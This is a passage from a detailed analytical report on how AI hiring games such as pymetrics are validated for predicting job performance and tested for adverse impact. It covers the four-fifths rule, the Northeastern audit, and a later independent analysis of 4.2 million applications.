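In a *concurrent* study, current employees take the test and researchers compare their scores with their current job performance. In a *predictive* study, applicants take the test and researchers compare the scores of those hired with their later performance. The insurer could finish a concurrent study of its 150 agents within weeks, while a predictive one would take a year or more. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80% of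 the studies in meta-analyses of hiring tests are concurrent.

A concurrent study can mislead because experience may change how employees play. An insurance agent who has heard "no" from customers every day for five years may have learned to recover quickly from a loss in a game. If so, the job taught the agent to recover quickly, and hiring applicants who already do so may not produce better agents. Employees also have less at stake than applicants, so they may play less carefully. Their scores tend to span a narrower range than applicants' scores, because the employer turned some people away and others have left.

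A model trained on current employees may reward habits they picked up on the job, so experience can distort both the model and any later check on it.

These differences don't always matter. In *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?*, Fine (2025) used the same assessment and performance measure for 5,822 existing and prospective customers of two large financial institutions. The assessment predicted equally well for both groups, even though the prospective customers had tried to make a good impression. That is encouraging for concurrent studies, but a job might train people in what the test measures, while being a bank's customer probably doesn't.

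### Correcting for unreliable ratings

When the criterion is a supervisor's rating, the correlation comes out too low, because part of each rating depends on who gave it. The standard correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the criterion)

Suppose the agents' game scores correlate at 0.20 with one supervisor's ratings, and the reliability between supervisors is 0.65, the more recent of the two main estimates. The corrected correlation is 0.20 / √0.65 = 0.20 / 0.81 = 0.25. This estimates how well the scores would predict error-free ratings. The correction makes studies easier to compare but doesn't improve the insurer's hiring decisions.

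Sackett and colleagues point out that when two estimates of reliability are equally credible, anyone who wants to avoid overclaiming should use the higher one. The correction formula also treats everything that supervisors agree on as performance, including any prejudice they share. If the games favour the same people as that prejudice does, the correction also enlarges the effect of the prejudice.

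### Correcting for a narrow range of scores

*Range restriction* lowers a correlation when the people in a study have a narrower range of scores than the applicants do. Suppose scores correlate at 0.40 with sales among all applicants, and an insurer hires only from the top half of scorers. If scores and sales follow bell curves, the correlation among the people it hires will be about 0.25. The test predicts sales among applicants as well as before, but the correlation is lower because the insurer has no sales data for low scorers.

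Researchers can reverse the effect if they know U, the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the staff's. When the employer selected on the test alone, the formula is:

corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among staff, after any correction for unreliable ratings. If r is 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.29 when applicants' scores vary 16% more than the staff's, and 0.36 when they vary 49% more. More often, the employer chose people partly or wholly by other means, and other formulas cover those cases.

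In a concurrent study, researchers seldom know U, because the applicants the employer had already rejected never took the test. Researchers usually have to estimate it, and psychologists have been arguing since 2022 about how.

### The dispute over cognitive ability tests

For more than twenty years, the standard figure for how well cognitive ability tests predict job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens lowered it to 0.31 in a 2022 paper. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, an article from SIOP, the US-based society for work psychologists, quotes Sackett calling the 2022 paper the most important of his career.

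Sackett and his co-authors argue that researchers can measure how much hiring narrowed the range of scores only if they have applicants' scores, which come from predictive studies. In many of those studies the employer used the test to hire, so the range narrowed a lot. Earlier meta-analyses applied the average correction from such studies to all the others, including concurrent studies of people who had been hired by other means. A selection method narrows the range of a new test substantially only if the two correlate at about 0.7 or more, and different kinds of hiring method rarely correlate above 0.5. Sackett and his co-authors therefore corrected only where they had a sound basis for doing so.

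*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, a 2024 meta-analysis, lowered the estimate again. The data behind the 0.51 were at least 50 years old. The new analysis used only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. One proposed explanation is that the older studies mostly covered manufacturing jobs, while performance now depends more on teamwork.

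| Estimate for ability tests | Corrected correlation | Chance that a top-half scorer is also in the top half for performance |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and co-authors, 2022 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 57% |

The percentages assume bell curves, and a useless test would give 50%.

Several psychologists rejected the revision. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) objected that range restriction may be present even when information about it is missing. They cited evidence that the standard deviation of ability scores is typically only 70-odd per cent as large among staff as among applicants. Where applicants' scores are missing, they would estimate the spread from national figures, reduced somewhat because the applicants for any one job vary less than the whole workforce.

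Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that they favour correction whenever the data exist. Both sides cited a 1984 review of ability tests, which found average observed correlations of 0.34 in concurrent studies and 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer hadn't used the test to hire. Those figures are close, as the critics said. But the average was 0.26 where the employer had used the test, which fits the view that using a test narrows the range of its scores more than anything else does.

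The best evidence against the old figure of 0.51 comes from the US Employment Service's test data. That figure relied on Hunter's 1983 analysis, which estimated that applicants' scores varied about 50% more than those of staff in a given job. Sackett and colleagues applied Hunter's method to a newer set of the Service's studies, with about 38,000 people, and allowed for applicants' scores varying less than those of the workforce as a whole. They estimated that applicants' scores varied 6% more than those of staff in a given job.

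Later work mostly supports the same conclusion. Steel and Fariborzi's *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (2024) identified the use of national norms instead of recent local applicant pools as a source of overestimation. Fine also found that correcting the concurrent results for range restriction would probably have overstated how well the assessment predicted applicants' performance. The critics still disagree, and several of them co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

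Larger corrections would not easily bring the estimate for modern jobs back to 0.51. With a reliability of 0.52 and Hunter's large range correction, the two formulas above raise the recent 0.16 only to 0.32, although some formulas for indirect selection would raise it further. Defenders of 0.51 also need to show that the recent studies are unrepresentative. One suspicion was that many were designed to show that a newer test could improve on predictions from ability tests alone. Sackett and colleagues reported in their reply that studies with and without that aim gave similar results, as did unpublished studies from consultants.

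### What this means for ability games

Vendors of ability games often rely on the track record of ability tests. In their paper on HireVue's games, Leutner and colleagues cite the 0.51 figure as a reason to use such tests in hiring. They ran four studies, covering agreement with an ability test, fairness, anxiety and applicants' reactions, but did not measure job performance in any of them.

Borrowing evidence this way weakens it. HireVue's game scores correlated at 0.5 with the ability test. If the games predict job performance only through what that test measures, their correlation with performance is roughly the product of the two correlations. With the 1998 figure, that is 0.5 × 0.51, or about 0.26. With the figure for this century, it is 0.11, and about 54% of top-half scorers would then be in the top half for performance. The correlation could be higher if the games also measure something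 useful that the test misses, or lower if they don't measure the part of ability that matters at work. HireVue would have to compare scores with performance to find out.

Leutner and colleagues cite two studies of schoolchildren as direct evidence that game-like tasks predict something outside the test. In one, scores on memory and speed games correlated about as strongly with school performance as with a reasoning test. In the other, a game-like task distinguished pupils with low achievement in mathematics from typical pupils. Given one pupil of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 90% of the time. Both results are promising for games as tests of learning, and Sackett and colleagues note that ability tests have long predicted success in training very well. An employer that puts its recruits through a long and expensive course may have good reason to use an ability game, but neither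 study shows that the games identify good insurance agents.

Recent reviews don't establish whether game scores predict job performance. *Convergent Validity of Game-Based Assessment* (Fadillah, Hidayat and Santoso, 2025) is instead a meta-analysis of whether the scores agree with other measures of the same traits. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues still hoped that a body of evidence on gamified tests would build up. Oh and colleagues, who disagreed with them about much else, also expected most of the studies comparing new tests with older ones to come later.

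### What this means for models trained on staff

Evidence that ability tests predict job performance doesn't carry over to fit scores, because one employer's model may reward slow, careful play that another's penalises. Each model, or at least the general method used to build such models, needs its own evidence.

The 2022 figures give vendors some support, because the methods that predicted best were those designed for a particular job. *Structured interviews*, which put the same job-related questions to every applicant, had the highest average, 0.42. *Empirically keyed biodata*, a questionnaire about people's past in which each answer is weighted by how well it has predicted performance, averaged 0.38. It is probably the traditional method most similar to a pymetrics model, since both use data rather than theory to determine what counts. But keyed biodata needs large samples of people whose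 performance is known, whereas a pymetrics in group was small and its out group came with no performance data.

How well a method predicts job performance can also vary a lot between settings. In about one setting in ten, the correlation between structured interview scores and job performance would be below 0.18, so even the method with the best average sometimes predicts poorly.

Neither the 2020 audit nor the later study by Bommasani and colleagues tested whether pymetrics' models predicted job performance. It is unclear whether pymetrics or Harver has since published the confidential validation results that Wilson and colleagues urged the company to release.

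### Four examples from the pymetrics patent

The company's patent, *Systems and Methods for Data-Driven Identification of Talent*, gives some results from real employers. Example 19 uses the model from Example 18, which was trained on data from four top performers at a 22-person consulting firm.

| Example | People | What counted as success | Model's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 235 student applicants to the consulting firm | Getting an offer | 5 of the 28 it picked | 8 of the 94 the firm picked from CVs |
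| 20 | 782 salespeople at one company | Being a top performer, according to the company | Over 95% classified correctly | None |
| 21 | 163 summer associates at two other consulting firms | Staying in consulting | 19 of the 21 it favoured | 17 of the 24 who got offers |
| 22 | 13 associates with offers from one of those two firms | Accepting the offer | Average fit score of 69% for the ten who accepted | 35% for the three who declined |

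Example 19 is the most informative. Its figures appear to come from one set of interviews, although the patent presents them as three uses of the model. The firm interviewed 94 applicants chosen by their CVs and made eight offers. Four offers went to the 18 applicants whom the model had also picked, and four went to the other 76. The firm also interviewed ten people whom the model had picked from the 141 rejected on their CVs, and made one of them an offer. Adding the 18 and the ten gives the 28 applicants and five offers that the patent reports for using the model in place of CVs.

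If the model had picked its 18 people at random from the 94, four or more of them would have received offers only about 4% of the time, so the model had probably learned something about whom the firm wanted. The firm held about 12 interviews for each offer when it relied on CVs. With the model it would have held fewer than six, but it would also have made five offers instead of eight. The claim that the model finds talent that CV readers miss depends on a single offer.

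An offer shows that the firm's interviewers liked an applicant, but she may not do good consulting work. Example 19 doesn't measure how anyone performed after being hired. A firm that was poor at choosing consultants could get the same figures.

Example 20 comes closer to measuring job performance, because the company had classified its own salespeople. But accuracy was measured on the same people used to train the models, which also undermines Example 18. Only 538 of the 782 employees had completed at least 12 games by the end of the month.

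Example 21 counts consultants as successes if they stay in the industry, regardless of how well they do the job, so an excellent consultant who leaves to run a client's business counts as a failure. The patent doesn't report how many of the 163 students stayed in consulting, so the model's 19 out of 21 may not be much better than the usual rate. Even if the model's 21 picks and the firms' 24 were entirely different people, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about one time in ten. The patent also describes building the models from students who worked at these firms, so the models may have been tested on the same people they were built from.

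Example 22 reuses one of those models and has only three people in one of its two groups. It reports 13 offers from the firm over two summers, while Example 21 reports eight for the same period. Accepting an offer is also an odd sign of quality, because the strongest students often have several offers to choose from. A model that finds people likely to accept could therefore steer a firm away from those students.

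### When the same managers judge twice

Predicting a firm's offers is one example of a more general problem. Suppose the insurer's managers like calm people. They name mostly calm agents for the in group, and the model learns to recognise calm play. The insurer then hires 40 people, half of them calm. A year later, the same managers rate the new agents.

| New agents | Rated good by managers | Sold more than the median |
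|---|---|---|
| 20 calm agents, with high fit scores | 15 | 10 |
| 20 other agents, with lower fit scores | 5 | 10 |

In the insurer's predictive study, which tested real applicants and followed them for a year, fit scores correlated at 0.5 with managers' ratings and at 0 with sales. The 0.5 is higher than the average for structured interviews, but it shows only that managers still favor the kind of people they favored before. Correcting for unreliable ratings would raise it further.

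Managers usually know something about who works well, so agreement between fit scores and their ratings may reflect both good judgement and consistent personal preferences. The insurer can't tell from the ratings alone how much each contributes.

Length of service has a similar weakness. People tend to stay longer under managers who like them, so a model that has learned the managers' preferences will appear to predict retention. Managers can also make a score's prediction come true. If they know which new agents were "Highly Recommended" and give them the best territories, those agents will sell more even if the games measure nothing relevant to sales.

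### What would count as an independent check

An independent criterion is one that the people who chose the in group can't influence. Nobody who produces it should know the applicants' fit scores, and the insurer should choose it before seeing any results. Ratings from supervisors who didn't help choose the in group would help a little, though those supervisors may share the company's tastes.

Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, looked separately at supervisors' ratings, production records, work sample tests, instructors' ratings and grades. Of these, production records and work sample tests depend least on a manager's opinion. In US Army research in the 1980s, for example, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer marked each step on a checklist. The insurer could record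 new agents advising an actor playing a customer and ask an outsider to mark the recordings.

How well a test predicts job performance can depend on how performance is measured. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, point out that ability tests predict handgun marksmanship better than they predict supervisors' ratings of overall performance. They take this as a reason to doubt the ratings, and Sackett and colleagues accept that ratings may leave out part of the job. But a work sample shows what someone can do while an examiner watches, and an agent who does excellent work for that hour may not put in the same effort for the rest of the month.

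Output measures are reliable only if they cover enough time. In a study of supermarket cashiers, the number of items they scanned per minute in one week correlated at about 0.80 with the number in another, and a four-week average had a reliability of 0.95. Insurance sales probably vary much more from week to week, so the insurer might need a full year of figures, adjusted for territory.

The study would also need about 194 new agents to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20, which would take nearly ten years at 20 hires a year. A vendor could reach that number much sooner by combining data from its clients. pymetrics had 156 clients between 2018 and 2022, so two hires from each would have made 312 people. It would need more than two from each, though, because sales at one company aren't comparable with repairs at another. The vendor would have to compare people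 doing the same job for the same employer and then combine the results. The combined result would be an average for the method, and a particular employer's model could still be much better or worse.

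## How models are tested for group differences before use

Before pymetrics deployed a model, it checked whether men and women, and people of different races, would pass at similar rates. This check doesn't require sales figures or ratings, so a company can run it on every model, which it can't do with a study of job performance.

### The impact ratio at two cut-offs

The check uses the impact ratio, which is the lowest selection rate of any group divided by the highest. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. pymetrics calculated one ratio for sex and another for race and ethnicity, where it compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white players and those who belonged to two or more groups.

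Suppose the insurer's model gives women slightly lower scores than men:

| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 50% | 42% | 42 / 50 = 0.84 | Passes |
| 70th percentile | 30% | 23% | 23 / 30 = 0.77 | Fails |

Both rows describe the same model and the same people. If scores follow bell curves, the women's average is about 0.2 standard deviations below the men's, and this gap produces a lower ratio as the cut-off rises. If the insurer set a cut-off that only 10% of men passed, about 7% of women would pass and the ratio would be 0.69.

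To satisfy the four-fifths rule at both the 50th and 70th percentile cut-offs, a model needs a gap of less than about 0.18 standard deviations between the groups' average scores. The 70th percentile is the stricter test, since the 50th alone would allow a gap of 0.25. But if the employer interviewed only the top tenth, a model that only just met the 0.18 limit would have a ratio of about 0.72 between the groups' selection rates. An employer that works down a ranked list has no fixed cut-off, and Raghavan and colleagues note that the four-fifths rule has no clear equivalent for rankings.

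The ratio also takes no account of chance, so investigators usually ask whether the gap is statistically significant as well. Bommasani and colleagues use this formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. With 100 men and 100 women, the gap at the 70th percentile gives a z of only 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 of each, z is 5.0. The gap at the 50th percentile would also be significant with 2,000 of each, but the model would still pass there because its ratio is above 0.8.

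Frida Polli, the co-founder of pymetrics, told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" and that most common hiring practices fail it. The company's white paper, *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*, reports that for every 100 white applicants selected, cognitive tests select 32 applicants of colour and CV reviews select 74. As impact ratios, these would be 0.32 and 0.74. The white paper doesn't give the pass marks behind these figures, and a stricter pass mark lowers the ratio. Still, a model that reliably stayed above 0.8 would be a real improvement on either method.

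### Searching for a model that passes

pymetrics measured selection rates on the bias group, the 10,000 or more past players who had stated their sex and race. According to the company, it drew them from a pool of more than 600,000 people and matched them to the job for language, for web or phone play and occasionally for region.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the auditors' report to the company by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, is the fullest public account of the next step. The software first showed the data scientist how strongly each gameplay feature was correlated with sex and race, and she could remove any that were obviously biased. It then searched for a set of features that would identify the in group well with little difference between demographic groups. Trying every combination of 64 features would mean training more than 18 quintillion models, so pymetrics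 used a *beam search*, which changes a few promising combinations a little at a time, keeps the best and repeats. pymetrics kept the details of its version secret, but the auditors confirmed that the impact ratio helped guide the search.

Suppose the search offers the insurer's data scientist three models. In this invented example, accuracy is the chance that the model scores a random member of the in group above a random member of the out group:

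| Model | Accuracy | Ratio at 50th percentile | Ratio at 70th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| B | 74% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| C | 69% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Model A fails at the 70th percentile. Under the pymetrics procedure, the insurer would get model B, the most accurate model that passes, rather than model C, which treats the groups most alike. Under pymetrics' documentation, data scientists were to prefer the less biased model only when two models were equally accurate. If no model passed, the job analyst went back to the client to refine the definition of the job, choose better incumbents or find better measures of their performance. If this still didn't produce a compliant model, pymetrics deployed none.

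Model B's ratio of 0.83 is uncertain. With about 2,000 people in each racial group, a measured ratio of 0.80 at the 70th percentile could reflect a true ratio anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.89. The search and the final check also used the same bias group, so the search would tend to favour models that happened to do well on those people. A second bias group, held back for the final check, would have given a more reliable test.

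The finished model doesn't use anyone's sex or race, so a man and a woman who play identically get identical scores. But the company chose the model's features partly by looking at how men and women in the bias group scored, so information about sex shaped how the model scores everyone. Raghavan and colleagues place this among methods that use group data when building a model but not when scoring a person. Vendors prefer these methods because US law restricts treating individual applicants differently by race or sex.

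A more direct way to equalise selection rates is to rank applicants only against their own group and select the same share of each. The US Employment Service did this by race with its General Aptitude Test Battery until the government challenged the practice, which Congress banned in 1991. Ranking within groups preserves the order of applicants in each group, while removing features from the model may change it. Suppose women click less than men on the balloon task, but women who click more also tend to sell more. Removing clicks from the model would narrow the gap between the sexes but make the model worse at predicting which women will sell more.

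HireVue and pymetrics both reported that they could remove features linked to sex or race with little loss of accuracy. But for a pymetrics model, accuracy meant recognising the employees the client had chosen. A small loss on that measure doesn't show how much removing the features affected the quality of the people hired.

### The Northeastern University audit

pymetrics and Northeastern University signed a contract for an audit in March 2020, and four of the university's computer scientists carried it out that summer. They set out to answer five questions:

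| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the source code | Yes, for both sexes and all five racial and ethnic groups |
| Did models take sex or race as an input? | Checked what data the training used | No, and no obvious stand-ins such as postcodes |
| Could a client get a biased model past the test? | Supplied manipulated in groups | They couldn't find a way |
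| Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | Examined the review procedure | Possible, but the safeguards were reasonable |
| Did the way pymetrics prepared its data distort the test? | Filled in missing data by other methods | Not enough to change the result |

The auditors worked mainly from eight *notebooks*, documents in which data scientists keep code together with its results. One was the blank template that pymetrics staff used to start a project. Six came from recent projects whose models had gone into use. pymetrics had picked five of these at random from the previous six months, and the sixth was included because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness testing. The auditors focused mostly on the eighth notebook, which came with its full data. They also watched an employee build and deploy a model, to check that the company followed the process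 shown in the notebooks.

To attack the fairness test, Wilson and colleagues imagined a client that wanted a biased model and was willing to lie. Such a client might supply an in-group of only white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 people. The auditors created in-groups with too many players of one kind and ran them through the software. It either found no model that met the four-fifths rule and stopped, or found one that did. The auditors counted both outcomes as failed attacks.

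The software placed fewer restrictions on pymetrics' own data scientists, who could train a model, skip the fairness test and upload the result without the production system testing it. The company relied instead on its long checklist and a second data scientist's review, so two people would have had to work together to release a biased model on purpose.

The auditors examined missing data in the most detail. Black players tended to have more gaps in their results than others, so filling the gaps with medians could have distorted the comparison between groups. To test this, the auditors took the 8,120 players in the bias group who had no gaps, deleted between 10% and 50% of their values and filled them back in using seven methods. The median reproduced the original data least accurately. They then repeated the fairness test on the client's model, filling the gaps in the bias group with each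 of the other methods. The model still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off they tried up to the 80th percentile.

That model used 44 features and was 72% accurate, by the same measure as models A to C, where guessing would give 50%. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had "passed the audit", subject to the limits they set out.

Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule, the groups it compared, or its practice of testing models after training them. They also left out the validity of the games and scores, data privacy, the company's later checks on real applicants, its newer number and logic games, and any process customised for a client. Leaving out customised processes matters because a client could ask pymetrics to compare different groups or even replace the four-fifths rule.

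The auditors also agreed not to look at combinations of sex and race. A model can treat each separately in a perfectly equal way and still disadvantage Black women:

| 100 applicants in each group | Women who pass | Men who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 60 |
| White | 60 | 40 |

If half of the women, men, Black applicants and white applicants pass, the impact ratios for sex and race are both 1.0, even if Black women pass only two-thirds as often as Black men. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2020), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, had already criticised hiring vendors for comparing groups by only one characteristic at a time. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of characteristics but worried about the law. They explain that regulators didn't ask for such a test, so a client that accepted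 a less accurate model to pass it could face a legal dispute.

An agreed standard gave the auditors something definite to check, and they credit much of the audit's success to pymetrics having already written down what it claimed to do. But because they only checked whether the company met that standard, they could not establish whether the standard itself was good enough.

### Who paid and who wrote

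pymetrics paid for the audit, and the auditors acknowledged that this would raise legitimate doubts about their objectivity. They gave two reasons for taking the money. If only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and this one depended on the work of graduate students, who should be paid. pymetrics paid the university through a grant and not the auditors directly, and it paid in full before it saw the findings. The auditors didn't tell the company which tests they would run.

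The contract let the auditors publish unfavourable results, but they first had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. The company could review their documents, but the auditors had the final say over the text. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson published the contract, the budget and his agreement not to work for a competitor of pymetrics.

The four academics wrote the audit report to the company by themselves, and later wrote the better-known conference paper with four pymetrics employees. According to the paper, the employees contributed to its background, design and discussion but not to the results. The verdict is the same in both documents, but some of the paper's wording is kinder to the company. The service is "designed to filter out applicants" in the report and "designed to surface the applicants with the greatest potential" in the paper. In the report, the academics suggest that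 the four-fifths rule may put compliance "above the values of all other stakeholders", such as job seekers. The same passage in the paper doesn't mention job seekers.

Wilson and colleagues report that when the auditors trained new models on data with the gaps filled in differently, one had a clearly better impact ratio than pymetrics' model at the 80th percentile, but recognised fewer of the in group (68% against 75%). The joint paper says only that they found no alternative that "outperformed" the original in fairness or predictive performance, and omits the figures for brevity. That claim is defensible if "outperformed" means better on one measure and no worse on the other, but a reader of the paper wouldn't learn that there was a fairer model that recognised fewer of the in group.

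Outside reviewers mostly thought the pymetrics audit was good of its kind. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* found it much more thorough than an audit that HireVue had commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA, which examined documents about a single assessment without analysing the data or the models. Brookings also noted that the pymetrics auditors did not publish bias statistics for finished models. Their report does chart the impact ratio of one client's model, but this is little evidence about the others. Brookings advises auditors not to assume good faith. Wilson and colleagues did assume it, trusting that the code and data they received were the ones in use, though the live demonstration gave them some assurance. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) was more favourable and presented the audit as an example of a company being held to account.

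Other critics objected to paid audits in general. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing firm, told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that she had turned down companies that insisted on reviewing her findings before release. HR Brew (2022) found that pymetrics, HireVue and a chatbot vendor used the word "audit" for quite different exercises. A company may also advertise a narrow audit as a broad one. In its white paper, pymetrics described its platform as "audited for fairness" by Northeastern, although the university had checked only one product against one rule.

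Auditors who stay independent of a company may get less access to its system. For *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), researchers bought memberships of Humantic AI, a service that predicts applicants' personalities. The company noticed and offered to collaborate. To avoid a conflict of interest, the researchers declined, giving up possible access to its data and models. Wilson and colleagues needed pymetrics's cooperation to read its code, which was the only way to answer most of their questions. The payment is a reason to want a second audit by someone else, but nothing in the published record suggests that it changed the findings.

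### When applicants differ from the bias group

An impact ratio measured on one set of people may not hold for another. Raghavan and colleagues point out that the same assessment may produce different gaps between groups among recent graduates in Michigan applying for sales jobs and among people without a high-school diploma applying to stock warehouses in New York.

Suppose the men and women in the bias group are of similar ages, and the insurer's model scores women 0.1 standard deviations lower on average. At a cut-off that 30% of men pass, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.89. But the insurer's advertisement attracts mostly young male graduates and women in their forties returning to work. Older players tend to be slower at Tower of London, and the model gives higher scores for speed. If this widens the gap to 0.3 standard deviations, the ratio among real applicants is 0.68,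 even though the model is unchanged and the test before deployment was correct for the people it covered.

pymetrics could give some assurance about who was in its bias groups. Its players came from 191 countries, about 40% of them from the United States, and its recent models covered 16 of the 23 major occupational groups in a US government classification. People who refuse to state their race might also play differently. The company reported that more than 75% of players answered its survey, and it compared their answers with records from four clients. It found that people were more willing to tell pymetrics than the employer, and that this held across demographic groups. But some clients didn't let pymetrics ask. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues later obtained, only 40.2% of applicants had stated their race, so applicants to some employers had little or no chance of being in a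 bias group.

The auditors thought repeating the test on real applicants was a reasonable remedy, since no reference group can match every job. But the repeat test comes too late for people the model has already turned down. When Bommasani and colleagues checked individual positions, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten positions.

### When scores predict better for one group

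A model can also pass equal shares of two groups while choosing well in one and badly in the other. This is differential validity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the insurer, and half of each would make good agents:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 50 | 50 |
| Good agents among those who pass | 35 | 25 |
| Good agents rejected | 15 | 25 |

The impact ratio is 1.0. The model's choices correlate at 0.4 with being a good agent among the men but not at all among the women, so the insurer's choices among women are no better than chance. This could happen if the in group had 65 men and 10 women, and good female agents played the games differently from good male agents.

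The harm can also grow after hiring. If the insurer hires at random from those who pass, 70% of the men it hires will be good agents, but only half of the women will be. Managers who see this may conclude that women are worse at selling. They would then name fewer women for the next in group, and the next model would be built on even less information about what good women agents have in common.

A bias group cannot reveal differential validity, which means that scores predict job performance better for one group than for another, because its members have never done the insurer's job. The insurer would have to track the performance of the people it hired. If the correlation between scores and performance were 0.4 among men and 0.2 among women, the insurer would need about 325 new agents of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A vendor could combine data from several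 clients to reach that number, but Raghavan and colleagues argue that vendors have little incentive to look, because the law emphasizes selection rates. Wilson and colleagues named differential validity as an open question for future audits.

### Whether equal selection rates repair a bad definition

Equalising selection rates can sometimes correct for a biased list of good employees. Suppose the supervisors who recognised all 50 good men but only 42 of the 50 good women rated every woman too low by the same small amount, but ranked the women correctly among themselves. Because their order is correct, the insurer can rank women separately and pass the top 50, and the extra eight will be exactly those the supervisors overlooked. Dropping features until the pass rates match may let in a different eight.

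Even a perfect adjustment for group differences leaves other faults in place. Suppose the insurer counts only policies sold, and many of its top sellers push customers into cover they don't need. A model trained on those sellers learns to favour applicants who play the games as they do. The insurer may then find a compliant model that passes equal shares of men and women, but that model still favours pushy applicants of both sexes over careful ones, so customers are no better off.

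The auditors' attack on the software shows that a fairness test can work as intended without correcting a skewed definition of a good employee. They used an in group weighted towards white men, and the software still produced a compliant model. But the model had learned what a good employee was from those men. The search for a compliant model had removed much of what distinguished them by race and sex, but kept other differences between them and the public. Some of these differences might help a person sell insurance, and others might come from having attended the same universities or pleased the same manager. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues warn that the idea of the "best performing" employee can itself be biased, whatever fairness method a vendor applies. They also note that the vendors' tests didn't cover social class, so a definition that favoured people from wealthy families could pass.

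pymetrics recognised the danger in its competitors' products. Its white paper warns that if an employer's successful staff are all white because of biased hiring and promotion, tests modelled on them will almost certainly favour white applicants. Its answer was that software, unlike people, can be corrected. This is a strong argument about group differences. A manager with the same narrow idea of a good agent, reading CVs, could reject good applicants and discriminate by race as well, and nobody would calculate his impact ratio. The employer also has its own reasons to correct a definition that brings in poor agents, while applicants have little power to correct one that discriminates against them.

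The employer's reasons are weaker than they seem, because it never finds out which rejected applicants would have done well. When a model passes the ratio test, there are also two fewer occasions to question the definition of a good employee. pymetrics went back to the client about its choice of incumbents only when it couldn't find a model that passed, and US guidelines generally require an employer to show that a test is valid only if it has adverse impact.

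Results from the search for a model can help show where a group difference comes from. Suppose the insurer's first model, before adjustment, has an impact ratio of 0.55 for women, and the final one has a ratio of 0.85. The low first ratio could come from the games, since men and women play some of them differently. But if other insurers' first models, built from the same games, mostly start at around 0.8, the more likely cause is this insurer's list of good agents. An insurer that sees only the final ratio has no reason to recheck its list, but pymetrics could have given its clients both figures, because its software logged intermediate results as it built each model.

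## What happened across real jobs

Bommasani and colleagues, from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, were the first independent researchers to check how pymetrics' models treated real applicants. They used the company's records of the 4.2 million applications it scored between December 2018 and December 2022 to study whether racial groups passed at different rates in particular jobs, and whether the same people failed wherever they applied.

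### The records and their limits

pymetrics supplied the data under a written agreement, which the researchers published with their paper. The company could read the paper 30 days before publication and remove confidential information, but it couldn't block or change the findings. It could also start fixing any problem the researchers found and have its efforts described in the paper, which mentions none.

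Each record covers one application and gives the date, employer, position, model used and score. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics did in its published results, so "passing" here means only that the applicant scored above 0.5.

About 40% of applicants stated their race. Of all applicants, 16.8% said they were Asian, 14.2% white, 3.6% Black and 3.0% Hispanic. The researchers did not guess the race of the rest. Many applicants lived outside the United States. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London.

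### The pooled results

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. Researchers at pymetrics itself had earlier reported similar results.

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) also reported ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, with an overall verdict of "PASS". The outside audit, prepared for a New York City law, covered a year of applications to employers with a presence in the city. pymetrics did the calculations itself, and the auditors reviewed them.

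The audit's tables contradict each other. One lists 197,821 men, but the men in the table that splits applicants by both sex and race add up to 237,416. Most likely, someone swapped "male" and "female" in one of the tables. The impact ratio for sex is about 0.975 either way, but a reader can't tell whether men or women had the lower pass rate.

Harver tells candidates that its yearly audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant", but the auditor, BABL AI, wrote that it did not certify the model as free of bias. Both the audit and pymetrics' earlier analysis combined many jobs, which can hide large differences within individual jobs.

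### How pooling hides a difference
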